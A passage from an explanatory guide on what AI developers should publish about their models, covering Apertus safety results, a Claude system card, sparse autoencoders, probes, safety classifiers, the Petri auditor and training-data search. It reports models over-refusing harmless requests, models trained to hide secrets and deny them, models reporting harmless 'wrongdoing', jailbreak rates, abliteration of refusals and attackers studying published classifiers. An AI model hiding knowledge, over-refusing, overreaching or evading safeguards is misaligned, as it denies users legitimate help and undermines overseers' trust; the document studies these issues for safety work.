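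Describing the method also shows which comparisons are valid. The Apertus team measured false answers with the HalluLens benchmark but used a smaller language model as the judge than the benchmark's creators did, so it tells readers not to compare its scores with the official leaderboard. The team also tried a third judge, which changed the rates by at most two points, so the choice of judge probably matters little for its own comparisons.

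Most of the Apertus results come close to the highest level. The developers published their evaluation code and the settings for each benchmark, many of the tests are public, and anyone can download the models. Even with the same code, an auditor who can only query a hosted model has a harder time. Many benchmarks compare the probabilities a model assigns to several given answers, and many hosted services don't reveal these probabilities. The Apertus team had this problem when it wanted to compare answer quality across the companies that host its models. Several of those companies, and the team's own service, lacked the necessary interface.

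A developer that keeps its weights closed has more reason to publish raw outputs than one that releases them, because outsiders may be unable to generate the same evidence. Outsiders can still learn a lot through an API. Solaiman mentions that they used a public testing tool from EleutherAI, a research group, to work out the undisclosed sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models.

### What a single number hides in the Apertus safety results

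The Apertus safety table has one row for HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The 8-billion-parameter model complied in 26.5% of attempts. The text beside the table splits this figure into the two rates mentioned earlier: 1.3% for direct requests and 31.5% for jailbreaks, which are text written to get round a model's refusals.

The midpoint of 1.3 and 31.5 is 16.4, so the headline can't be a simple average of the two rates. If it pools all the attempts, then the share of jailbreaks, *w*, has to satisfy

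31.5*w* + 1.3(1 − *w*) = 26.5

which gives *w* ≈ 0.83. That would fit a test with five jailbreak prompts for every direct request. The same model would get a very different headline from a different mix:

| Mix of prompts | Headline for the same model |
|---|---|
| Direct requests only | 1.3% |
| Half direct, half jailbreaks | 16.4% |
| One direct request to five jailbreaks | 26.5% |
| Jailbreaks only | 31.5% |

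A school worried about pupils typing in bad requests would conclude from the 26.5% alone that about one in four succeeds, when the measured rate is about one in 77. A company expecting deliberate attacks would underestimate the problem from the same figure, since nearly one jailbreak in three works.

The headline is also hard to use for comparisons. Version 1.5 improved by 8.7 points on the previous version's 35.2%, but changing the mix to half and half would lower the headline by 10.1 points without changing the model. OLMo 3 7B, from the American institute Ai2, scored 21.0% in the table, which is better than Apertus, but it could still be much worse on direct requests. Very low headlines are easier to interpret. Qwen3.5 9B, from Alibaba, scored 1.6%, so if it faced the same mix, it can't have complied with more than about 2% of the jailbreaks.

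Even the split figures leave out a lot. The test was in English only, according to the appendix of settings, while the developers' manual tests found fewer refusals in Serbian. A model can also get a perfect score on HarmBench by refusing everything. On a set of hard but supposedly harmless requests, refusals by the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 3.6% after its first stage of post-training to 81.5% at the end. Xu and colleagues caution that some of those requests deserve a refusal, so only the trend is meaningful. A deployer should still read the 1.3% alongside this steep rise.

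Because the developers published the whole table, readers can also check the prose against it. Xu and colleagues fairly describe the toxicity of the models' writing as low throughout, but it rose between versions. In the multilingual test, it went from 4.7% to 7.9% for the smaller model and from 3.7% to 7.0% for the larger. They also describe the models' vulnerability to image-based attacks as within the normal range. These attacks succeeded against the smaller model 38.0% of the time, and three of the four similar-sized models in the comparison had lower rates.

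### When to hold back the details of a test

The Apertus developers keep their manual test criteria private to avoid helping malicious users, which makes sense for weapons. Judging whether instructions would work requires knowing what working instructions contain, so a detailed scoring guide can reveal part of them. Publishing the test prompts would also let attackers see which ones got the most useful answers. The developers don't mention it, but a public test's questions can also end up in training data, which makes later scores on that test less meaningful.

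Secrecy is a problem here because these tests can block a release. Readers know that the weapons instructions lacked information someone would need at home, but they don't know how much information would have been enough to block the release, how many cases the team tried or how close the worst one came. A team that wants to release its model also has a reason to choose a lenient threshold. Nothing suggests that the Apertus team did so, but a reader who sees only the verdict couldn't tell.

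The full review, available on request, and the tests by outside experts limit this problem. The threat model that the team published for each test also helps, because it describes the assumed attacker and that attacker's goals, so readers can see what the test left out. But a review on request is a weaker safeguard if the developer doesn't say who qualifies to receive it and whether recipients may publish their disagreements.

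On balance, the developers were right to withhold the prompts, answers and detailed scoring guide. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the number of cases, the scoring scale, the results by language or the testers' qualifications, none of which would help anyone build a weapon. Not every unpleasant subject needs a secret test, either. For sexual abuse, the team used a benchmark based on published decisions of the Swiss Supreme Court.

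A developer may leave out results because publishing them would be dangerous or because the test may not be valid. Xu and colleagues did not report their manual tests on suicide and self-harm because they couldn't be sure the tests measured what they were supposed to. That is a good reason, and they were right to state it, since a reader might otherwise assume that the results were either fine or too dangerous to publish.

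### Claude Opus 5.5, a model with documents but no weights

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 accompanied the model's release on 22 September 2026. Anthropic keeps the weights closed, so the card is one of the main sources on what the model can do and how dangerous it is. It covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, hacking, how the model handles harmful requests and how it behaves when carrying out tasks on a computer.

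Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 includes results that don't flatter the model. In tests of computer tasks without the extra safeguards that customers get, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. In longer conversations, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 5, on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), gives more emphasis to the model's record score in an automated audit of its behaviour, though it acknowledges that this testing still has limits. Someone deciding whether to let the model operate a computer should read the card as well as the post.

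Admitting weaknesses makes a document more credible, but it doesn't let anyone check the document's other claims. The next table lists five claims from the card's summary and what an ordinary customer with API access could do to test each one.

| Anthropic's claim | What a customer can check | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely refuses harmless requests | Send it harmless requests and count the refusals | Anthropic's exact figure, unless the prompts are public |
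| It matches or beats Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every reported hacking test | Try public exercises until the safeguards step in | Results from the internal tests, or with the safeguards off |
| A version with reduced safety training was slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1 at running a simulated influence campaign | Very little | The version itself, which customers can't use |
| Internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI | Test the model on research tasks | Anthropic's records of its own work |
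| Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | Look for one | Proof that none exists |

Customers can check everyday behaviour fairly well. But the claims that matter most for catastrophic risk depend on special versions of the model, internal tests or company records, so readers have to trust Anthropic or someone to whom Anthropic gave access. Some of the reasoning is also in other documents. Anthropic's judgment that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) is low carries over from a risk report published in August, so an auditor has to read that too.

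METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, was one of the outsiders with early access. METR (2026) assessed whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Its staff could query the model for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks, including a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and then approved the final text for the system card.

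METR states these terms, including that Anthropic did not pay for the work, and also describes the work's limits. METR did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and its summary does not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic writes that external testing was consistent with its own conclusion about AI research. METR's part of that testing supports a claim about capability and speed. It does not show that Anthropic followed its safety policy or that the model is safe in general. METR also queried the model for only ten days, while Anthropic worked with it for much longer.

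### How much companies disclose

System cards vary a lot between companies. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called OpenAI's card for that model stingy compared with Anthropic's very long ones, and thought it revealed relatively little about what was going on. This is one reader's opinion, and even a long card can consist mostly of scores that nobody can reproduce.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a more systematic comparison, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. In the third edition, from December 2025, the average across 13 companies was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training,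 and the use and effects of their models after release.

The fall is partly due to changes in the Index. It added new indicators and scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages aren't fully comparable. The Index also rewards disclosure rather than accuracy, so a company can earn credit for describing an evaluation that no outsider can repeat.

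### Signs of poor documentation

Readers should be suspicious of documentation that omits what the developer didn't test. The Apertus report is unusually clear about this. Xu and colleagues take two standard lists of AI risks and mark each risk as fully tested, partly tested, untested or not applicable. They say they ran out of time to add a test of how people relate to the model as a companion, and did not specifically test financial, legal or electoral advice. A bank considering Apertus for customer service would learn from this that it has to do its own testing.

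Hand-picked examples are another bad sign. Solaiman noted that developers of closed image generators had showcased only pictures of animals and human silhouettes, which made it hard for outsiders to judge how the systems depicted people. A developer does something similar in a system card by including a few impressive transcripts without explaining how it chose them or how often the model does as well.

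A record of corrections is also useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, has a dated list of changes at the front. One entry concerns ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Anthropic had written that it trained the model only on the public training puzzles, but the training data had also included public test puzzles. The company added that its reported scores came from a separate set it had not trained on, and it replaced a chart that showed scores on the public test set. An outsider without the training data probably couldn't have found this mistake. If a card has no version number or date, readers can't tell whether the developer has corrected it, or even whether it describes the model they are using.

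Small slips in reporting numbers can also mislead readers. The Apertus developers write that one toxicity-detection score rose by 11.4%, but it rose from 70.4 to 81.8, which is 11.4 percentage points, or about 16%. They also report the image-attack results as a failure rate in the text and as a success rate in a table, though they warn the reader about the switch. Neither slip changes their conclusions, and readers could spot both because the developers published the underlying figures.

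## Decide which inspection tools and safety classifiers to release

Benchmark results show how often a model fails, but Xu and colleagues concede that their results for Apertus 1.5 don't explain why it fails. A developer can also publish tools that help outsiders look for the causes, or tools that block some failures. These tools differ in cost and in whether they need the model's weights.

| Tool | What it does | Cost to make | Who can use it | Needs the weights? |
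|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Splits a model's internal numbers into features that people can label | Very high for a full set | Researchers who can run the model | Yes |
| Linear probe | Looks for one property, such as a false claim, in the same internal numbers | Low, given labelled examples | Researchers and deployers who can run the model | Yes |
| Safety classifier | Labels requests and answers as harmful or harmless | Moderate, since it means fine-tuning a second model | Anyone who deploys a model | No |
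| Automated auditor | Uses one model to question another, and a judge model to score the conversation | Low, apart from the price of running the models | Anyone who can query the model | No |

A developer that keeps its weights closed gains little from publishing a sparse autoencoder or a probe, but it could host an inspection page instead. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such tools, has an interactive demo for Google's Gemma 3 models. Classifiers and auditors work on text, so a developer can publish them even if it doesn't release the model.

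### How a sparse autoencoder works

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, so reading activations one at a time isn't very informative. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual hypothesis, called superposition, that the model encodes more features than the layer has activations, so the features have to overlap.

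A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to separate them. Researchers build and use one in four steps:

1. They run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations, *x*, at one place in the network.
2. An encoder turns *x* into a much longer list, *f*, in which almost every entry is zero. This is the sparse code.
3. A decoder rebuilds *x* from the code. Each entry in *f* has its own direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active entries, each multiplied by the size of its entry.
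4. After training, the researchers look at the text that triggers each entry and give the entry a label.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give the equations. With *E* and *D* for the encoder and decoder matrices, and *b* and *c* for constants learned in training, they are

*f* = σ(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

where *x̂* is the reconstruction. The function σ sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises the loss

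*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is λ times the number of non-zero entries in the code.

A toy example shows the trade-off between the two terms. Suppose *x* has two numbers, and the code has three entries with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of *x* with each direction, the constants are zero, and every threshold is 4.5. For *x* = (3.1, 3.9), the encoder computes 3.1, 3.9 and 4.98. Only the last value passes the threshold, so the code is (0, 0, 4.98) and the decoder returns about (2.99, 3.98).

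The squared error is about 0.02, so if λ is 0.1, the total loss is 0.12. The code (3.1, 3.9, 0) would rebuild *x* perfectly, but its two active entries would give a loss of 0.2, so training favours the single entry. If λ is only 0.01, the loss is about 0.03 for the single entry and 0.02 for the exact code, so training favours the exact code. The features that researchers find therefore depend partly on the λ they chose, which is a good reason to publish versions with different settings, as Lieberum and colleagues did.

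If the third entry turned out to be active mainly in fraudulent emails, researchers might label it "online scams". Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) shows a real feature of this kind. With millions of features, people can't label them all by hand. The release's technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes an automated method. A language model is given passages that do and don't trigger a feature and writes an explanation. It then uses that explanation to try to pick out the triggering passages from a shuffled list. A label that fails this test is a poor guide to the feature, and even one that passes can miss what the feature does on unusual text.

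### Gemma Scope and its successor

Google DeepMind has twice paid for a full set of these tools and given them away. Both releases cover its open-weight Gemma models:

| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2: every layer of the 2B and 9B models, three layers of the 27B | Gemma 3: every layer of all five sizes, from 270M to 27B |
| Versions | Mostly base models, with some tools for the 9B chat model | Base and chat versions of every size |
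| Stored activations | About 20 pebibytes | About 110 petabytes |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |

The first release has more than 400 sparse autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity levels. Together they contain more than 30 million features, though many probably overlap. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% as much computing power as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The second release needed roughly five times as much storage as the first.

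Few universities could pay for this, which is the best argument for having the developer do it. The developer also has the right text to train on. The Gemma teams trained their autoencoders on text from the same distribution as a Gemma model's pretraining data, whereas outsiders working on a model with unpublished data have to guess at a substitute. Once the tools exist, the developer can share them at almost no extra cost. Google published both sets under a licence that allows reuse with credit, even though Gemma 2 has a more restrictive custom licence.

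Updating the tools for a new version of a model takes fewer resources than starting again. McDougall and colleagues made autoencoders for the chat models by fine-tuning the base models' autoencoders on conversations. They took the users' messages from public datasets and had Gemma write the replies, so outside groups could use the same approach after fine-tuning their own Gemma model.

Gemma Scope 2 also has many more transcoders than the first release. An autoencoder describes the activations at one point, while a transcoder approximates the calculation that one part of a layer performs. Researchers can link the features of several transcoders to trace how the model got from a prompt to an answer. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends transcoders for this tracing and ordinary autoencoders for finding features connected with a particular behaviour.

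None of these tools fully describes a model. When researchers replace a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's predictions get worse, and they mainly judge the autoencoder by how much worse. McDougall and colleagues say that there is still no consensus on a reliable measure of quality, and that autoencoders miss some features entirely. An auditor who finds no feature for deception therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't deceive.

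### What researchers found with the first release

Google DeepMind credits the first Gemma Scope with helping research on hallucination, safer training and information that a model has but does not disclose. The research on undisclosed information is *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). Cywiński and Ryd are from Polish institutions and the University of Oxford, but three of their five co-authors had worked on Gemma Scope.

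The researchers trained models to use information while denying that they had it. One model gave answers suited to a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. Another hinted at a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Both were versions of Gemma 2 9B, which the researchers could use partly because sparse autoencoders for it were already public. A third model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, followed an encoded instruction and refused to reveal it.

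Training on a narrow set of examples can leave unusually obvious traces in the activations. To avoid making the task too easy, Cywiński and colleagues mixed ten times as much unrelated chat into the training data for the two Gemma models. They gave a smaller language model the output of each inspection technique and asked it to guess the secret. For the autoencoders, this output described the most active features, with less weight on features that are active almost everywhere.

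The autoencoders consistently helped the smaller model guess correctly. In one example, which the researchers picked for clarity, the model refused to state the user's gender while its activations contained strong signals for "female". But in every setting, the best techniques involved writing the start of a reply and letting the model continue it, without looking inside the model.

Cywiński and colleagues note that outside auditors usually can't see a model's internals before release. Going by this test, a developer with closed weights could help those auditors more by letting them write the start of a reply than by building an expensive set of autoencoders. However, the researchers planted the secrets, and the guessing model knew what kind of secret to look for. The study didn't test cases where nobody knows what to look for, which is where an autoencoder should be most useful.

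### When a simpler probe does better

A linear probe takes little computing to train, much less than a sparse autoencoder, but researchers must first choose a property and label examples as having it or not. They then record the model's activations for each example and fit one weight per activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results to get a score.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, especially for kinds of prompt absent from the training examples. The team then made fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. It still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later, hoping other researchers would find the tools useful. McDougall and colleagues list comparisons with simple baselines among the open problems that outsiders could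 now study.

Autoencoders are still useful despite this result, because the two tools do different jobs. A deployer that wants to catch one known problem should try a probe first. A researcher investigating an unexplained behaviour may have no labelled examples, and an autoencoder doesn't need them. Still, a developer with a limited budget should probably release a few well-tested probes, with the examples used to train them, before considering a full set of autoencoders.

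### Apertus Claritas and the exploding activations

When the Apertus developers released version 1.5 of their models, they also launched Apertus Claritas, a public platform for studies of the models' internals, including exploratory work and negative results.

One of the studies tested hallucination probes that other researchers had developed. The probes worked on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B but failed on the 8-billion-parameter Apertus. Xu and colleagues report that they failed because Apertus's activations grew about a hundredfold towards the deeper layers. After the researchers normalised the activations and fixed a numerical precision problem, the probe reached an AUC of 0.90. This means it scores a randomly chosen hallucinated example above a randomly chosen correct one 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

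Fixing the probe didn't make Apertus hallucinate less. But the diagnosis revealed something about the model that ordinary benchmarks had not, and it gave the developers a reason to reconsider how they regularise (limit the growth of) certain parameters in continued pretraining. Xu and colleagues count the diagnosis among three findings from the platform that informed the 1.5 release.

Before using the probe, a deployer would need to know, besides the AUC, how many correct answers it would flag at a given threshold and whether it works as well in Serbian as in English. If only one answer in 20 were wrong, even a good probe could flag more correct answers than wrong ones.

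A second study trained probes to predict when the model was about to start repeating itself. The probes detected this before the repetition appeared in the text, most reliably from layer 15 onwards. A deployer could in principle use them to stop or redirect an answer while the model is still writing it. The third study found that suppressing the model's internal direction for a widely used language worsened translation into related languages such as Galician and Afrikaans. Suppressing the direction for one of these smaller languages had almost no effect on translation into the widely used one. More data in a small language may therefore not be enough to improve the model's performance in it.

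All three studies required the weights but little else from the developers, mainly code and a place to collect results. Publishing failures is also worthwhile, because the next team to try a hallucination probe on a model with very large activations will know what to check.

### Safety classifiers that others can run

Because a safety classifier is a separate model, a company can use it to guard another developer's model. When the classifier flags a message, the company can block the exchange or send it to a person for review.

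In December 2023, Meta published the first version of Llama Guard, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on labelled conversations. It takes a text and a list of hazard categories, outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and lists any categories that apply. In Meta's tests, its area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is a perfect score, was 0.945 on prompts from Meta's own test set and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a public set of real messages to a chatbot. ToxicChat has its own definition of toxicity, so part of the drop may reflect disagreement about what is harmful. A deployer whose rules differ from Meta's will face the same kind of disagreement.

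OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard to address this problem and published its weights in October 2025, in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The operator writes its own policy, and the model takes the policy and the text as input and reasons before classifying the text. A games company and a medical service can therefore use the same classifier with different rules, and change those rules without retraining it.

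OpenAI tested whether its two gpt-oss-safeguard models could apply several policies to the same text. Both did slightly better than GPT-5 with reasoning, but even the larger one got every policy right on fewer than half of the texts. OpenAI warned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better on a specific risk, and that reasoning about every message is slow and expensive. A busy service might use a small, fast classifier for most messages and gpt-oss-safeguard only for uncertain cases.

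Published classifiers are also useful for research. The Apertus developers used Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's classifier, to judge the toxicity of their models' writing in one safety benchmark. Because the classifier is public, other teams can score their own models in the same way. But if it misses some kind of abuse, every team that relies on it will miss it too, and their results will agree because they share the same error.

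### Petri, an automated auditor

A classifier checks one exchange at a time, so it can miss problems that appear only over a long conversation or when a model can send emails and change files. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, to look for these problems.

A researcher writes a short description of a situation to test. One language model, the auditor, turns it into a scenario, plays the user and simulates the results of any tools the tested model calls. If a conversation is unproductive, the auditor can go back and try a different approach. Another model, the judge, scores each transcript for traits such as deception or flattery, so that people can read the most worrying ones first.

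Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 of these descriptions. In one set of scenarios, the tested model worked inside an organisation and came across apparent wrongdoing. Some models tried to report it even when the act was plainly harmless, such as a company putting sugar in sweets. This suggests they were responding partly to the way the story was told and not to actual harm. A benchmark with fixed questions would probably have missed this.

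Petri needs only the ability to query a model, so outsiders can use it on closed models as well as open ones. This makes it one of the few tools they can use to check some of a closed developer's claims about its model's behaviour. Petri's scores are less trustworthy than its transcripts, because a language model assigns them and can be wrong. The tested model may also detect that the situation is artificial and behave better than usual. In January 2026 Anthropic published a second version, with more scenarios and changes meant to make the tests look more realistic.

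A developer that uses such a tool should publish the scenario descriptions, the judge's instructions and the names of the models that acted as auditor and judge. Different auditors will find different problems, so a low score for bad behaviour is hard to interpret unless readers know how thoroughly the auditor tested the model. The developer may have good reason to keep some scenarios private for future tests.

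### Attackers can study a published guard too

People who want to evade a safety classifier can study it more easily once its developer publishes it. The usual reply is that defenders can also study it, report its failures and help improve it. Zingg and colleagues agree that openness can help defenders as well as attackers, but they argue that the benefit to defenders is limited for now, because developers have no simple and robust way to patch a language model after someone finds a weakness.

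Their objection is weaker for a separate classifier on a hosted service, because the operator can replace the classifier without retraining the main model, and users can't keep using the old one. Publishing it is then a reasonable risk if the developer expects to receive reports and has the staff to act on them. If the developer doesn't plan to update the classifier after publishing it, attackers will keep learning about it while it stays the same.

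The risk of releasing a safety classifier also depends on where else the developer uses it. If the same classifier protects the developer's own product, attackers can practise evading it in private, where nobody can notice them or close their accounts. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing a related classifier and keeping the one it relies on private. It should then disclose that the two differ, because test results for one don't necessarily apply to the other.

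Nobody can make users of an open-weight model run a safety classifier, so a malicious user doesn't need to evade it. For this reason, Casper and colleagues exclude filters from their list of technical safeguards for open-weight models, though they write that filters can be very valuable to release alongside the weights. A classifier released with the weights helps a school or company that wants to protect its own users, but the developer shouldn't count it as a protection when estimating the worst case.

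Inspection tools can also be misused. Google DeepMind hopes that researchers will use Gemma Scope 2 to understand how refusals work, but someone could use the same knowledge to weaken them. The added risk is probably small, because an attacker who has the weights can already remove refusals without sparse autoencoders like those in Gemma Scope 2. The Apertus developers did this to their own models with abliteration, a technique that finds a direction in the activations associated with refusing and suppresses it.

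### What to publish with each tool

For most developers of open-weight models, the best first step is to name a classifier that works with the model and publish results for the two together. The developer doesn't have to build one. Deployers need to know how often the classifier misses harmful text and how often it blocks harmless text, in each language the model supports. The rate of blocking harmless text matters for Apertus 1.5, for example, because the model already refuses many harmless-looking requests and a strict classifier would block more.

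Probes and autoencoders work only with activations from a particular model version and layer, so the developer has to state both exactly. A user who fine-tunes the model should test the tool again before relying on it. For an autoencoder, the developer should also give the reconstruction error and the average number of active features. The developer should release feature labels with the passages that trigger each feature, since a short label such as "online scams" can make a feature seem better understood than it is.

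Outsiders can check most of this by running the tool. They should be more sceptical when a developer of an open-weight model calls a classifier one of the model's safeguards without mentioning that users can leave it out.

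## Decide how to open the training data

Auditors who analyze a model's risks and people who want to repeat its training need the same data. The developer can choose how to open that data, and some forms of access allow much more auditing than retraining.

### Six forms, from a summary to the filtering code

| Form | What outsiders can do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Learn the kinds of source, the languages and rough amounts | Nobody can check it |
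| List of sources | Look up each dataset and its licence | Without versions and proportions, the real mixture stays unknown |
| List of links | Download most of the material again | Pages change, disappear or get a new licence |
| Search tool | Look up a phrase, a person or a test question | People find only what they think to search for |
| Full data | Count, scan and retrain | The developer can't recall copies, and may face lawsuits |
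| Full data with filtering code | See how the developer got from raw text to training text | Attackers can study the filter |

In a training data summary, such as the one the European Union asks developers to publish, a developer can accurately report that it respected opt-outs without disclosing how it treated sites whose owners' wishes it didn't know. Many website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers to stay away. The Apertus developers honour these requests, even for pages that crawlers collected before the owner objected, but they don't know every owner's wishes. Xu and colleagues report that dropping the sites on their opt-out list removes about 2% of MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images, while keeping only the sites that appear in a database of robots.txt files would have removed about 96%.

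Summaries can also be wrong by accident. The Apertus team threw away its first pretraining run for the 8-billion-parameter model partly because the run had silently left out the best English web text, the mathematics and the code. The files sat in people's personal directories, and the team had no single list of them. A summary written from the plan would have described data that the model was not trained on.

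A list of sources is more useful if it specifies the version of each dataset, as the Apertus list does. The Apertus report also gives proportions. For example, one dataset of English web pages supplied 47.5% of the text in the first two stages of pretraining and 20.5% in the third. Zingg and colleagues don't count a list as open data if it refers to filtered or deduplicated subsets that the developer hasn't released, since outsiders can't tell which documents the developer kept.

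A list of links becomes less reliable over time. Zingg and colleagues mention the books in the RedPajama dataset, which are no longer available, and a collection of Finnish news whose licence changed. Someone can also replace the content behind a link with text or images meant to corrupt future models. A developer can publish a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) beside each link so that downloaders can detect changes, but the hash can't restore the original.

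Downloading data from billions of links can be difficult even when the links work. A small fraction of the links in the Apertus image datasets were on security blacklists. The downloads set off alarms at the Swiss supercomputing centre, and repeated attempts led internet providers to block an address that the centre's other scientists also used. The team stopped the downloads and built a filter, which rejected fewer than 0.01% of them in its first full run. A small university group might not be able to build such a filter.

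Publishing the processing code with the data also helps the developer. Automatic clean-up rules deleted parts of the Apertus training text midway through the project, and the team recovered because it had a script to rebuild each dataset.

### How OLMoTrace searches trillions of tokens

A search tool comes closest to allowing auditing but not retraining, because people can look up a suspicious sentence without getting the whole corpus. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes an answer from one of Ai2's OLMo models and shows, within seconds, which parts appear word for word in the trillions of tokens the model trained on. Ai2 also publishes the data, so the tool mainly saves people from storing and processing it. A developer that has no right to redistribute its data could host the same kind of tool.

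Reading the whole corpus for every question would take far too long, so OLMoTrace relies on an index called a suffix array. A suffix is everything from one token to the end of the corpus, and the suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes in sorted order. For a corpus that consists only of "the cat sat on the mat", it looks like this:

| Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|
| 2 | cat sat on the mat |
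| 6 | mat |
| 4 | on the mat |
| 3 | sat on the mat |
| 1 | the cat sat on the mat |
| 5 | the mat |

Suppose the model writes "a dog sat on the rug". The program looks up "sat on the rug", which would fall between the fourth and fifth rows. Sorting puts texts with the same beginning next to each other, so the longest match, here "sat on the", must be with one of those two rows.

The search stays fast as the corpus grows because each comparison halves the part of the list left to search. Searching a corpus of *N* tokens takes about log₂*N* comparisons, which is 3 for this example and 42 for a corpus of four trillion tokens.

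*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, sets out the steps that turn these lookups into a result:

1. The program splits the model's answer into tokens.
2. From each token that begins a word, it finds the longest match in the corpus.
3. It adjusts the ends of each match so as not to break a word.
4. It drops any match that lies inside a longer one. In the example, "on the" goes because "sat on the" contains it.

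OLMoTrace then retrieves documents that contain the remaining matches and ranks them with BM25, a standard formula for scoring how well a document fits a query.

### What a match proves

A match proves that the words were in the indexed data. If the index covers everything the model trained on, the words were also in its training data. A match doesn't prove that the statement is true, since the matching document may be wrong. It also doesn't prove that the model got the words from that document, since a common phrase may appear in thousands of others.

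The survey's worked example is a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. One match ends with "she won the 1988" and the next starts with "Eurovision Song Contest". Because the program always takes the longest match, the break means that no document in the corpus contains the model's exact sentence. The model may have combined several sources or reworded one, and the matches alone don't show which.

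A missing match proves even less, because each renamed variable in copied code interrupts the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than the rival on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. A person or model that copies code and renames the variables could therefore escape a search for exact matches.

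Finding the training examples that caused an output is a separate problem. *TRAK* (2023) describes one method for doing this and a way to test such methods. Researchers fine-tune a model on a set of short texts and identify the facts it gets right only after this training. The method then has to find the texts that express each fact. But this test rewards finding texts that state the fact, and the model might have learned it from hints in other texts. The direct way to show that a document caused an answer is to retrain the model without that document, which is too expensive to do for every question about a large model.

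### Checking whether a model trained on the test

If the developer publishes the training data, anyone can search them for test questions. Otherwise, users have no reliable way to tell a capable model from one that trained on the test.

The usual check for leaked test questions counts the runs of consecutive words that a training example shares with a test question. A 12-word question, for example, contains five runs of eight words. Changing only the last word leaves four of the five matching, an overlap of 0.8, but changing the sixth word leaves none, because every run includes it. Light rewording can therefore make the check miss a leaked question. The check can also mistake two unrelated examples for a leak because they share some standard instructions.

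The Apertus developers ran into the second problem often. They compared their fine-tuning data with 595 benchmarks, using a similarity threshold of 0.5, and then read samples of the matches. They found 9,114 matches in PangeaInstruct, a multilingual dataset, and estimated from a random sample of 100 that about 71% were real translations of test questions. That estimate could be off by roughly nine points either way, but even the low end means more than 5,000 leaked questions. In another multilingual dataset, almost everything they removed was harmless. They kept the strict threshold anyway because they judged that losing some good data wasn't critical.

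The text check failed for images because the questions follow templates, which made nearly every hit false. The team instead compared fingerprints of its training images with those of about 950,000 benchmark images. This caught near-copies of ordinary photographs but confused satellite and medical images, many of which look alike.

With the full training data, outsiders can repeat the search for copied benchmark questions using other thresholds, or a benchmark that didn't exist when the developers trained the model. They can also find problems that such a search would miss. In one dataset of satellite images, 97.6% of the answers to yes-or-no questions are "yes". Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained on it may learn to favour "yes", and so score too well on a test drawn from the same source. Finding this imbalance requires the full data, because a search tool doesn't count answers.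 A search tool is enough to check a few dozen questions, though finding no copies doesn't prove that the model wasn't trained on them.

### What happened with LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with the text that accompanied each image. LAION, a German non-profit, published it in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. LAION never distributed the images, so anyone who wanted them ran a program that downloaded them from the links.

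In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online services, published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Thiel found 3,226 entries in LAION-5B that he suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

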